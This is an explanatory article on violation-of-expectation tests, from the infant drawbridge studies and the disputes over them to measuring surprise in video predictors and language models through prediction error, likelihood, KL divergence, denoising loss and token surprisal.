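# Violation-of-expectation tests for reading what an AI model believes without asking it

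## The infant experiments and what they test

A violation-of-expectation test is a way to find out what a subject expects without asking it. The experimenter shows the subject two nearly identical events, one of which breaks a rule, such as the rule that solid objects do not pass through each other. A stronger reaction to the rule-breaking event is evidence that the subject expected the rule to hold. Developmental psychologists devised the method in the 1980s for infants, who cannot talk. Other researchers have since used it with birds, apes, dogs and AI models.

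The method is useful when a subject can't answer questions, as with a five-month-old, or when there is reason to distrust its answers, as with a chatbot. Developers train chatbots to give certain kinds of answers, which may not match what the chatbots learned from their data. In both cases, researchers hope that a reaction to events will show something that a reply does not. Whether it does depends heavily on how the experimenter designs the two events, and psychologists have argued about that for decades.

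### The drawbridge study

*Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) reported the experiment that started the argument. Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had noticed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy after watching someone cover it with a cloth, although they can lift a cloth and grasp a toy. He concluded that for these infants the toy had ceased to exist. But searching requires lifting the cloth in order to grasp the toy, and infants only start to chain actions in this way at about nine months. They may have known where the toy was but been unable to organise the search. To distinguish between these explanations, the experimenters needed a test that required infants only to look.

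The apparatus was a small stage with a wooden screen hinged to its floor, which swung up and over like a drawbridge. Each of 21 infants, about five and a half months old on average, sat on a parent's lap facing the stage. The experimenters first habituated the infants, which means they showed each infant the same event repeatedly until the infant lost interest. In this event, the screen swung through 180 degrees, from flat on the near side to flat on the far side and back, with nothing in its way. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds or had watched for two minutes. The trials continued until looking time over three consecutive trials had fallen to half its level in the first three, which took a little more than seven trials on average.

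The experimenters then put a bright yellow box behind the screen, gave the infant two short looks at it, and alternated two test events. In both events, the screen rose and hid the box. In the possible event, it stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the box, and came back down. In the impossible event, it kept going through the space where the box stood until it lay flat, then swung back and revealed the box intact. The experimenters produced this effect with a one-way mirror and a second, identical stage. When the screen reached 120 degrees, an experimenter switched the lights so that the infant saw the reflection of the other stage, which had no box in the screen's path. The switch caused a slight flicker and some noise, so the experimenters had used the same switch throughout habituation. Two observers watched the infant through peepholes and timed its looking. They could not see the stage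 and did not know the order of events.

The impossible event repeated the swing that the infant had grown bored with a few minutes earlier, while the possible event showed a new, shorter swing. An infant who attended only to the screen, and thought the box no longer existed once it was hidden, should therefore have looked longer at the possible event. Instead, the infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0004).

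Baillargeon and colleagues inferred from this result that the infants understood two things. To find the full swing odd, an infant must represent the box as still there behind the screen and expect one solid object to stop another. The test cannot separate the two, so if the infants had looked equally long at both events, researchers could not have told which was missing. Null results with this method generally have this weakness.

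Psychologists describe infants who look longer at such an event as "surprised", and the word needs a caution. According to Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, infants rarely pull a surprised face at a violation; they are more likely to go still. In this literature surprise means only that the infant has detected a mismatch with what it expected. (Their overview is the fullest account of the method, though hardly a neutral one, since Renée Baillargeon was among its inventors. They acknowledge that their review takes a theoretical side.)

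### Novelty, familiarity and motion

In the drawbridge experiment, infants might look longer at a screen that swings through 180 degrees than at one that stops at 120 just because the full swing is more interesting to watch. Baillargeon and colleagues tested this in a control with 22 more infants, moving the box to one side so that neither swing was impossible. The overall preference for the full swing disappeared. Infants who saw the full swing first did look longer at it, but only on the first pair of trials. Equal looking was also ambiguous, because the infants might just have been staring at the box.

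Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, therefore took the box away altogether in the control condition, and tested younger infants. The mean looking times per trial, in seconds, were these:

| Infants and condition | Full swing (180°) | Short swing (112°) |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box behind screen | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box, fast habituators | 23.8 | 14.7 |
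| 3½ to 4 months, box, slow habituators | 23.5 | 27.7 |

The first two rows rule out the idea that the full swing is attractive in itself. The last two need more care because the youngest infants, taken together, showed no reliable effect, and Baillargeon divided them into fast and slow habituators only after looking at the data, which can turn noise into a finding. A further experiment with 24 infants, using a Mr. Potato Head toy instead of the box, then produced the same split. The fast group looked for 22.0 seconds against 14.2, and the slow group showed no reliable difference.

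A subtler objection concerns familiarity. Infants do not always prefer what is new. While they are still taking something in they tend to go back to it, and only later do they turn to something else. So an infant who had not quite finished with the full swing might look longer at the impossible event because that event contained the familiar motion, and physics would have nothing to do with it. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, put this into a small model. Write L for the general level of looking, S for the effect of a change in the swing since habituation, B for the effect of a change in whether the box is there, and P for the effect of impossibility. The model adds each effect where it applies and subtracts it where it does not. After habituation to the full swing with no box, the two test events give:

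- impossible event: L − S + B + P
- possible event: L + S + B − P

The difference between them is 2P − 2S. If infants understand the physics, P is positive and they look longer at the impossible event. But they also look longer at it if P is zero and S is negative, meaning that they prefer the familiar swing. The 1985 result alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

To separate the effects, Bogartz and colleagues habituated three groups of twelve infants to three different events (the full swing with no box, the full swing through a box, and the short swing up to a box). They then tested every infant on all three events, plus a short swing with no box. Looking times depended on how the test event related to the habituation event, and whether the test event was impossible had no effect. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen fewer familiarization trials were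 more likely to prefer the familiar swing. The researchers concluded that the drawbridge study is not evidence of object permanence.

The control without a box tests this argument directly. Without a box, neither swing is impossible, so the model's predicted difference between the full and short swings is just −2S. Baillargeon measured that difference at about −1 second, so S was close to zero and, if anything, positive. With that value of S in the model, nearly all of the 11.5-second gap in the experimental group has to come from P. S could have been different when the box was there, since a box gives the infant more to take in and could prolong its interest in the familiar swing, but assuming this gives up the simplicity that made the model attractive.

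The evidence on timing is mixed. A follow-up article, Bogartz (2000), compiled the trial counts. Infants of five and a half months preferred the familiar event after three trials and the new one after seven, while four-month-olds still preferred the familiar event after seven and switched by twelve. By those counts, the infants of 1985, who had seen about seven trials, should already have preferred novelty, which makes their preference for the impossible event harder to explain as a preference for the familiar. The younger infants of 1987 had seen about as many trials and could still have been in the familiarity phase. Yet it was the slow habituators among them, who had presumably taken in the least, who showed no preference for the familiar swing. Margoni and colleagues point out that a familiarity account predicts the reverse. Trials differed in length between laboratories, so none of these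 comparisons is exact.

The drawbridge experiment alone probably cannot settle the matter, and the better replies come from experiments without its confound. Margoni and colleagues describe one with no habituation. Infants of four and a half months saw a gloved hand release a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it, and in both cases the box stayed where it was. They looked longer at the floating box. When the hand kept hold of the box in the same two positions, the difference disappeared. Because the infants had no earlier event to compare against, a preference for the familiar or the new cannot explain the result.

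Another experiment in the overview used a toy rabbit that passed behind a screen with a window cut high in it. A short rabbit would have stayed hidden below the window, but a tall one should have appeared in it and did not. Infants of five and a half months looked longer when the rabbit was tall. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, and then looked equally long at both events. The test events were the same for both groups, but for the second group, another rabbit on the far side of the window could explain why none appeared in it. It is hard to see how an account based on motion or visual contrast would predict this difference.

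Critics answered with increasingly specific alternatives. One was that infants looked only at the strip of screen level with the rabbit's face, so they noticed the window only when the rabbit was tall. Margoni and colleagues reply that the window was about seven times the size of the rabbit's face, and that infants who watched both events in alternation would have had to notice it on one trial and miss it on the next. Critics also complained more generally that ruling out one low-level explanation leaves many others. Haith (1998), in *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition*, asked how much of the cognition was in the infant's head and how much in the theorist's, and called the prevailing interpretations "much too rich". Spelke (1998) disagreed, arguing that psychologists could adapt their tools for studying human cognition to children too young to speak. Nobody can refute Haith's complaint in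 general, but an experimenter can test a particular alternative by keeping the suspicious feature, removing the violation, and seeing whether the effect goes away.

The rule an infant expects to hold may be simpler than the one the experimenter has in mind. In a study of fairness that Margoni and colleagues describe, nine-month-olds looked longer when a person gave two items to one puppet and none to the other than when each puppet got one. The infants may have expected fair sharing, or only that similar puppets would have similar amounts of stuff. To test this, the experimenters ran a version in which the person only lifted covers to reveal items already in front of the puppets. If the infants had expected only similar amounts, they should still have looked longer at the unequal outcome, but they did not.

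An expectation also doesn't have to be correct for the test to detect it. Infants of seven and a half months were surprised when a box stayed balanced on a narrow support under the middle third of its base, which is physically possible. At that age they seem to follow a rule that a box will fall unless half its base is supported.

### Looking time across many studies

Single experiments with twenty-odd infants are fragile, and some critics have suspected that the whole literature is noise with a publication filter on top. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, examined this by pooling 76 published and unpublished studies of how infants reason about objects and agents, with 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old. For each study they computed two differences:

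- the expectation effect: looking at the unexpected test event, minus looking at the expected one
- the novelty effect: looking at the expected test event, which was new to the eye but broke no rule, minus looking at the last habituation or familiarization trial

Infants showed both effects, which were similar in size. They looked 2.1 seconds (about 25 per cent) longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and 1.7 seconds longer at expected but visually new events than at familiar ones. Measured relative to the spread of looking times, the expectation effect was small, at 0.29. It was in the predicted direction in 62 of the 76 studies.

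Tests for publication bias gave mixed results. One found that imprecise studies with weak or negative results seemed to be missing, but another found no sign of this. The most severe correction reduced the expectation effect from 0.29 to 0.17, which is still clearly above zero.

Different factors changed the size of the novelty and expectation effects, which is more telling for the dispute with Bogartz. If surprise at an impossible event were only a response to visual novelty, the same factors should strengthen both effects. The novelty effect was larger in studies that habituated infants fully and among infants who habituated faster, but neither factor made any difference to the expectation effect. The expectation effect was larger in younger infants, while age made no difference to the novelty effect. Kunin and colleagues conclude that novelty and expectation influence looking independently.

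This is good evidence against the simplest version of the novelty objection. But knowing that a second process drives looking does not tell us how rich the expectation behind it is. The finding about habituation speed also fits poorly with the 1987 result, in which fast habituators showed the effect and slow ones did not. The meta-analysis included neither of the two drawbridge papers. It also pools existing experiments, so it inherits any flaws in their design and cannot replace a new replication in many laboratories.

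Other measures do not always agree with looking time. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* reports an experiment that treated pupil widening as the sign of surprise. It found evidence of expectations about hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10 months, although looking times suggest that infants have them well before 10 months. Psychologists still disagree about whether to use the violation-of-expectation method. Paulus (2022) argues that it rests on too many questionable assumptions and that infant psychology should abandon it, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool that researchers have used in thousands of studies.

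The oldest disagreement is between the results of looking tests and reaching tests. Shinskey and Munakata write in *Familiarity Breeds Searching* that what infants appear to know depends heavily on how they are tested. Infants seem to understand object permanence within the first few months when tested by looking, but only several months later when tested by searching. One explanation is that infants have the knowledge but cannot yet act on it. The other is that looking measures something less than knowledge. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) tested the first explanation, framed as an inability to combine one action with another, and their results did not support it. The same two explanations are possible when an AI model's surprise disagrees with its answers.

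### What AI models predict

Researchers used the method on animals before they used it on machines. Rooks, birds of the crow family, look longer at pictures of an object floating in mid-air, one hanging against the side of a block with nothing beneath it, and one with only a sliver of its base supported. Margoni and colleagues report that chimpanzees reacted to the floating object and the barely supported one, but not to the one hanging at the side. So a subject can pass one such test and still lack the rule that a human adult would use, and the experimenter needs several pairs of events to find out which rule it has. The same overview notes that computer scientists have begun to use these tests on AI systems that learned from physically possible events, and it reports mixed results.

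Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long calculations that turn an input, such as a sentence or some frames of video, into an output. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, the network is given examples, its output is compared with the right one, and the weights are adjusted slightly to reduce the error. Afterwards the weights usually stay fixed. The numbers that the network computes between input and output are its *activations*, and they change with every input. Researchers can record all of a network's activations, but they can't record all the activity in an infant's brain.

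A video predictor takes in part of a video and predicts the rest, usually what comes next. Some predict the pixels of the coming frames. Others predict a compressed description of those frames, a list of numbers computed by another part of the network. The right answer during training is what the video went on to show, so nobody has to label anything or write down a law of physics. If a video predictor learns to expect that a ball rolling behind a sofa will emerge at the other end, it does so because the expectation lowers its *prediction error*, the distance between what it predicted and what then appeared.

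A language model does something similar with text. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it", a well-trained model should give a high probability to "shattered" and a very low one to "sang". Training on an enormous quantity of text raises the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

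A model trained only in this way continues text, and it may well follow a question with another question. Developers turn it into an assistant by *post-training*, which means training it further on example answers, on human judgments of which of two answers is better, or on rewards for completing a task. The model still computes probabilities for tokens, but it now gives higher probability to what a good assistant would say, or to what the raters liked. If raters preferred confident replies, modest ones, or particular opinions, the model learned to produce them, whatever else its training had taught it, and this is one reason to distrust its answers.

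Expectations, stated beliefs and held beliefs are easy to confuse. An *expectation* is what a model predicts will come next, based on what it has seen so far. A *stated belief* is what it answers when someone asks it directly. A *held belief* would be information that the model stores and uses across many tasks, whatever it says when asked; researchers and philosophers dispute whether models have any. In the glass example, the high probability of "shattered" is an expectation, and the reply "It would break" to a question about dropped glasses is a stated belief. Evidence for a held belief that glass is fragile would be the model using that same information to plan how to pack a box, pick a cup for a toddler, or find the mistake in a story where a wine glass survives a fall from a roof.

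Like an infant, a video predictor that produces only video has expectations but can't state them. A language model can answer questions, but it may have been trained to give particular answers. Its answers and expectations come from the same token probabilities, and it has no separate channel that holds its real opinion. When an answer differs from an expectation, the difference comes from the preceding text, which is a question for the answer and a story for the expectation.

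### The claim and how it can fail

Applied to models, the claim is that measuring surprise can reveal expectations that a model's answers don't show. Surprise here means any number that measures how far an event departs from the model's expectation, and it implies no feeling. The researcher builds matched pairs of videos or text passages that are identical except for the feature that makes one of them violate a rule. If measured surprise is higher for the violations across many pairs, with suitable controls, then training has produced something in the model that follows the rule. This result is most interesting when the model's answers show no sign of the rule or contradict it.

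Some steps are easier with a model than with an infant. Looking time is an indirect measure, because the infant has to notice the violation and care enough to keep watching, and may also look for unrelated reasons. A model's surprise can be calculated directly from its predictions. Infants also tire after a few trials, and Margoni and colleagues warn that looking times can show only whether a violation was surprising, not which of two violations was more surprising. Researchers can test a model on thousands of pairs without fatigue and get a number for each. However, a language model's training data quite possibly includes descriptions of the drawbridge experiment, so a researcher who borrows a famous test may be measuring the model's memory of it.

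One way the inference can still go wrong is that something other than the impossibility causes the surprise. A video in which a ball vanishes contains an abrupt change in the picture, which a model that has learned nothing about balls would also predict poorly. A sentence that describes an impossible event may contain a rarer word than the matching sentence about a possible event. The remedy is the control Baillargeon used in 1987 for the same problem with the 180-degree swing, which was to remove the box, keep the swing, and check whether the difference remained.

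Even when the surprise has the right cause, the expectation may not amount to a belief. A model can learn that "shattered" tends to follow "dropped the glass" without learning anything it could use elsewhere. Better controls on the matched pair will not reveal this, because the test has correctly measured a real expectation. Researchers have to look at what else the model does with the information, much as psychologists had to ask why an infant who stares at the screen does not reach behind it.

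## How a model's surprise is computed

Researchers have to calculate a model's surprise by comparing what it predicted with what came next, because neither video predictors nor language models output a number for it. There are several formulas for this, and they require different things from the model. The choice of formula can change which of two events counts as more surprising.

### Prediction error

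The simplest formula works on pixels. The researcher gives the model the opening frames of a video, called the context, and compares its prediction with the real frames that follow. Squaring the differences and averaging them gives one number for each predicted frame:

pixel error = average over all pixels of (actual value − predicted value)²

Pixel error works with any model that outputs frames, but it depends on much besides physics. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* that mistakes about large objects add more to the error than mistakes about small ones, because large objects cover more pixels. Texture has a similar effect. No model can predict where every leaf on a windy tree will be in the next frame, and the errors on the leaves can outweigh the error from a ball that vanishes in front of them.

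V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, predicts compressed descriptions of frames, called representations, instead of pixels. An encoder network computes the representations, and a predictor network estimates them for the parts of the video it has not received. During training, the developers hide blocks of each video and adjust the networks so that the predictor fills in their representations. Because the networks never have to reproduce pixels, the encoder can drop details that are impossible to predict, such as the exact positions of leaves on a tree.

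To measure surprise, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, hid the future instead of a block. The predictor receives C context frames and estimates the representation of the next M frames. A second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first, computes the representation of what really happened. Surprise at time t is the L1 distance between them, which is the sum of the absolute differences:

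Sₜ = ‖ predicted representation − actual representation ‖₁

If the prediction were (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and the actual representation were (0.2, 0.1, 0.4), the distance would be 0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. In practice the lists are far longer, and researchers often report the average difference instead of the sum. Garrido and colleagues then moved the window forward two frames and repeated the calculation, which gave a series of surprise values for each video.

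This measure needs a model built to predict representations, and it has a weakness that pixel error lacks. The model's own encoder produces the target against which the prediction is scored. If the encoder has learned to ignore colour, a ball that turns from red to blue will produce no error, even if the rest of the network predicts that colours stay constant. Each model also has its own units, so an error of 0.5 in one cannot be compared with 0.5 in another. Testing several kinds of change can show what information an encoder keeps. *LeWorldModel* (2026) does this with a small predictor of the same general type, changing an object's colour abruptly in some videos and teleporting it in others.

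### Likelihood and changed beliefs

Prediction error treats the prediction as a single guess. Some models instead output a probability distribution over what the next frame might contain, and for these the usual measure is the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −log p(observed frame, given the earlier frames)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) rises as the probability the model assigned to the observed frame falls. Pixel error is a special case. If a model treats every pixel as normally distributed around its prediction with a standard deviation of one, the NLL is half the summed squared error plus a constant. A model that also estimates its own uncertainty can give a better measure of surprise, because a failed prediction then raises the NLL more when the model was confident.

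Likelihood also works on whole videos. *PhiZero* (2026) describes a model that translates video into a "physical language" and compares the likelihoods of the resulting sequences. The researchers gave all the videos of one scene the same caption so the caption could not favour the possible or the impossible version.

Piloto and colleagues, who introduced the infant method to machine learning, wanted a measure closer to looking time. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi had found that people's looking times are well predicted by how far a new observation shifts an observer's beliefs, a quantity they estimated with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The equivalent for a model requires a network that represents the scene with hidden variables, z, and keeps two distributions over them. The prior, p(z), uses only the earlier frames. The posterior, q(z), uses the new frame as well. Then

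KL(q ‖ p) = sum over z of q(z) × log [ q(z) / p(z) ]

Suppose a single hidden variable records whether a box is behind a screen. If the prior gives the box a probability of 0.9 and the new frame lowers it to 0.1, the KL divergence is 2.5 bits. If the frame raises it from 0.9 to 0.95, the divergence is only 0.02 bits. A new arrangement of leaves has a tiny likelihood and therefore a high NLL, but it should barely change the hidden variables, so its KL divergence can be low.

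Their network had a memory and 256 hidden variables, and they tested it on simulated videos about five concepts: objects persist, keep their features, move along continuous paths, do not pass through each other, and stay inside a container when it moves. The videos about persistence adapted the drawbridge study. A plank fell on an object and came to rest either propped up by it or, impossibly, flat on the floor. A network might be surprised by flat planks in general, so the researchers added the reverse pair, in which the plank fell in an empty scene and ended up either flat or, impossibly, propped on an object that had appeared from nowhere. They also included planks that lay flat for ordinary reasons in the training videos.

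Piloto and colleagues trained a separate network for each concept, and the average divergence was higher for the impossible videos in all five sets of 8,000 pairs. The effect for containment disappeared when they trained one network on everything together.

With so many pairs, though, an effect can be statistically significant and still be almost useless for judging any one pair. A version of the continuity test with an extra pillar had a reported t-value of 5.11, which is significant. Over 8,000 pairs, that is a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. If the differences are roughly bell-shaped, the impossible video would get the higher surprise score in barely more than half the pairs. When objects changed places behind a screen, in scenes with more objects than the network had been trained on, the t-value was 136, or about 1.5 standard deviations, which is large enough to help in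 judging single pairs.

In *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023) checked whether the choice between NLL and KL matters. They trained a network on simulated videos of stacked blocks, collisions and objects passing behind pillars, and tested it on 80 pairs for each rule. They counted a pair as correct if the NLL was higher for the violation on most frames. Repeating the analysis with KL changed the results only slightly. This is reassuring, but their scenes were plain and tiny (64 by 64 pixels), with few of the unpredictable details that should make the two measures differ.

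How researchers use a measure may matter more than which one they pick. The same group's earlier paper, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics* (2022), used KL on a pair of test videos for each of four rules about how blocks support each other. During training, the gap between violation and normal event grew fastest for the rule that infants learn first and slowest for the one they learn last. The researchers took this as evidence that the network learned the rules in the same order as children. The 2023 paper used many more pairs and scored the network on how many it got right instead of how large the gap was, and the order no longer matched. Switching to KL made little difference there, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the different result. A larger gap for one rule may only mean that breaking it changes more of the picture.

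### Denoising loss

Many video generators are diffusion models, which do not predict a next frame at all. Their developers mix random noise into videos and train the network to estimate the noise. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Such a model gives no likelihood that is easy to compute, but its error in estimating the noise can stand in for one:

denoising loss = average of ‖ actual noise − estimated noise ‖², over noise samples and noise levels

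The evidence lower bound (ELBO) links the loss to the likelihood, so a low loss suggests that the model assigns the video a high likelihood. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) used the loss to compare simulated videos with matched versions that break a physical law. It added the same noise to both videos, at ten noise levels, because otherwise one video might score better just because its noise was easier. It counted an error whenever the impossible video's loss was no higher than the possible one's, so guessing gives an error rate of about 50 per cent.

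Yuan and colleagues treat a lower loss as equivalent to a higher likelihood. But the loss only gives a bound on the likelihood, and that bound may be looser for one video than for the other, so the video with the lower loss can be the less likely one. Their better argument is that ranking twelve video generators by this error rate moderately matched a ranking by people who rated the physics in the generators' own videos (a rank correlation of 0.44). They also suggest that some models did worse than guessing because an impossible motion can be visually simpler than the real one and so easier to denoise.

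The network receives the whole noisy video at once, including the frames after the violation, so the loss measures how well the frames fit together rather than whether the model predicted the next event.

### Surprisal, log-odds and entropy

Language models make the calculation easy, because they output probabilities directly. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, usually in base 2, which gives an answer in bits:

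surprisal = −log₂ p(token, given the preceding text)

Suppose that after "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it" a model gives "shattered" a probability of 0.6 and "bounced" a probability of 0.02. The surprisals are 0.74 bits and 5.64 bits, a difference of 4.9 bits. This difference equals the log-odds between the two continuations, log₂(0.6 / 0.02) = log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9. Each bit is a factor of two in probability, so a difference of 4.9 bits means "shattered" is about thirty times as probable as "bounced". For a continuation of several tokens, the researcher adds up the tokens' surprisals, each calculated given all the tokens before it.

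Surprisal can be computed for answers as well as for events, and it matters which one a study measured. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, gave models a statement and a question about it, stopped the text just before the answer, and measured the surprisal of "True" and "False", or of each number on a rating scale. These measurements give more detail than a single reply, but they still describe the model's stated belief rather than its expectation about an event, because they are based on the probabilities of possible answers to a question.

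Katz also calculated *entropy*, which people sometimes confuse with surprise:

entropy = −(sum over all options of p × log₂ p)

Entropy measures a model's uncertainty before it receives the next token. It is the average surprisal of all possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them. If two options each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, and so is the surprisal of whichever one appears. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, but the rare option would have a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Surprisal can therefore be high even when entropy is low. In a matched pair where the text is identical up to the critical word, the entropy at that point is the same for both versions, so it can't be used to tell which one broke the rule.

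To compute the entropy of a rating, Katz kept only the tokens for the permitted answers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. This preserves the answers' ranking by probability but hides cases where the model gave nearly all its probability to other tokens.

### Turning a series into a verdict

A video yields a surprise value for each frame or window, and the researcher has to reduce these to one score. The most common choices are the mean and the maximum. Here are some invented errors for a matched pair in which an object disappears in frame 3:

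| Video | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Impossible | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

A researcher who compared the means would mistake the possible video for the impossible one, but comparing the maximums gives the right answer. Counting the frames in which each video has the higher error, as Schulze Buschoff and colleagues did, would also fail, since the possible video has the higher error in three frames out of four. This can happen in practice when, for example, the object's movement is hard to predict, so the video becomes easier to predict once the object has gone. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) found real pairs in which averaging over the whole video gave the opposite result from measuring at the spot where the violation occurred.

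The maximum can also fail, because a larger error elsewhere in the video can hide the violation. Suppose that both videos open with a ball rolling into view, which no model could foresee, and that this produces an error of 0.70 in frame 1. The other errors are all 0.30, except for 0.55 in frame 3 of the impossible video, where the violation occurs. The maximum is 0.70 for both videos, so it doesn't reflect the violation. The mean does, at 0.40 for the possible video and 0.46 for the impossible one.

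Garrido and colleagues compared mean and maximum surprise on IntPhys, a benchmark of simulated videos in matched pairs. The mean was better for choosing the impossible video within a pair, with t-values of 9.7 to 12.2 across the three properties tested, compared with 6.8 to 8.9 for the maximum. When videos were scored one at a time, the maximum was better, with t-values of 4.3 to 8.4, compared with 2.7 to 3.1 for the mean.

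Both videos in a pair have the same objects, lighting and background, so whatever makes the scene hard to predict raises both scores and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. Only the sign of the difference matters. With a single video, there is no matching score to subtract, so the researcher needs a threshold that works for every scene. In the IntPhys videos about object permanence, the violation raised V-JEPA's mean surprise by about 0.008 within a pair, but the mean surprise of possible videos varied from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 0.016. Using the maximum surprise across frames instead of the mean helps because it discards most of the ordinary frames.

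Scoring by pairs also relies on knowing that exactly one of the two videos is impossible. Success on pairs therefore shows that the violation raises the model's surprise, which is a weaker result than recognising an impossible event shown alone. The same applies to text, where an unusual surname in an ordinary sentence can have a higher surprisal than the end of an absurd sentence.

### Settings that change the score

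Before applying any of these formulas, the researcher has to decide how much context the model receives and how far ahead it predicts. V-JEPA usually works on windows of 16 frames, so with two frames of context it must predict the next 14. Garrido and colleagues found that short contexts tended to work better. They suggest that it may be easier for the model to make a long prediction from frames where a ball is visible than to retrieve the ball from the early frames of a long context after something has covered it.

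Frame rate also affects the test. A 16-frame window covers about two seconds at 7.5 frames per second and about three at 5. If an object stays behind a screen for longer than the window, the model has no information that the object exists, and the test measures memory instead of knowledge of physics. Lowering the frame rate makes the window longer, but a quick collision may then fall between two frames.

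Tokenization, the way a model splits text into tokens, can change a score without changing the meaning. "Paris" with a space before it and "Paris" without one are different tokens, and the model divides its probability between them and other spellings. Each spelling of a common answer can therefore get a lower probability than a rarer answer with only one spelling. The length of a continuation also affects the comparison. A one-token continuation with a surprisal of 2 bits is less surprising in total than a three-token continuation with surprisals of 2, 1 and 1 bits (2 bits against 4), but more surprising on average per token (2 bits against 1.33). Neither measure is right in general. The safest design is to measure the same words in both versions and put the difference in the text before them, for example by comparing the surprisal of "shattered" after a dropped glass and after a dropped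 sponge.

The wording around a test can matter as much as the test itself. Katz had language models judge whether 100 statements were causal. A model with 3 billion weights scored 45 per cent with no definition of causality and 68 per cent with a full one. A model with 14 billion weights scored 77 per cent with no definition, 68 per cent with a brief one and 76 per cent with a full one, so testing it with only the brief definition would have underrated it.

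These choices are a problem when the researcher makes them after seeing the results. In the invented example above, someone who tried both the mean and the maximum could always report whichever gave the right answer. Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that gave the highest accuracy for each physical property and each model. They disclose this, saying that they wanted to know the best each model could do and that the benchmarks offer no suitable separate set for choosing settings.

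A model that guesses on 60 pairs, the number for each property in the public part of IntPhys, will average 50 per cent. If the researcher tries five context lengths and keeps the best score, the expected score rises to about 57 per cent, assuming the five results are independent. In practice they share a model and videos, so the real inflation is smaller. It is far too small to explain V-JEPA's 98 per cent on IntPhys, but it could account for a good part of the margin above guessing in a score of 55 or 60. When Garrido and colleagues used a single context length for everything, V-JEPA's scores fell somewhat but stayed well above guessing. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on some pairs and reporting the results on others.

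### Which signals outsiders can compute

Researchers can compute every signal that an open-weight model's design supports, because anyone can download and run the model, but they can compute almost none for closed video models. Error in a learned representation, KL divergence and denoising loss all require numbers from inside the network. Yuan and colleagues note that this makes their method hard to apply to closed generators, although the companies that own them could use it. Pixel error needs only the output, so an outsider could in principle submit the start of a video and compare the model's continuation with the real one. But a generator can continue the same video in many ways, so a mismatch may only mean that it produced a different plausible continuation.

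Surprisal is the one signal that companies have sold access to, as *logprobs*, and that access has been shrinking. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced that Google's cloud service would report log-probabilities for the token Gemini chose and for the top alternatives. By 2026, a developer, J_Kvt, reported on Google's forum in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, though the older 2.5 Flash still did. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user wrote that the feature had worked until that day.

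OpenAI's position is similar. The reference page for its interface, *Create chat completion*, warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. An error message that a user posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reads, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." According to another developer's post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, both models did return logprobs when reasoning was switched off.

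Even where the feature works, it is a poor fit for violation-of-expectation tests. These tests need the probability of words that the researcher chose, but the feature covers only the tokens that the model writes and a short list of alternatives at each step. If "bounced" is not on the list, the researcher learns only that it was less likely than every token listed. A chat interface also presents the passage as a message to answer rather than a story to continue. Researchers therefore need open weights for passages of any length. Katz's experiments, for instance, used the open Qwen2.5 models.

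## Video models and physically impossible events

Baillargeon and colleagues needed a one-way mirror and a second stage to make a screen appear to pass through a box. Researchers testing a video model can simulate the same event thousands of times while keeping everything else in the scene the same. Most of what researchers know about physical expectations in video models comes from a few public sets of such videos.

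### Five sets of test videos

IntPhys, which Riochet and colleagues first released in 2018, arranges its simulated videos in groups of four. In a typical scene, a screen temporarily hides part of the floor, and the four videos show every combination of a ball being present or absent before and after. Two videos are possible and two are impossible, but both kinds use the same beginnings and endings. A model that simply found balls (or empty floors) surprising would therefore get one possible-impossible pair right and the other wrong, and score 50 per cent. The videos test whether a model expects objects to persist, keep their shape, and move along continuous paths.

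GRASP (2024) has about 4,000 simulated videos and tests more physical rules than IntPhys, including gravity, inertia and collision. In a scene about support, an object pushed off a platform either falls or stays in the air. The videos are meant to be judged one at a time, so the pairs are less carefully matched than those in IntPhys.

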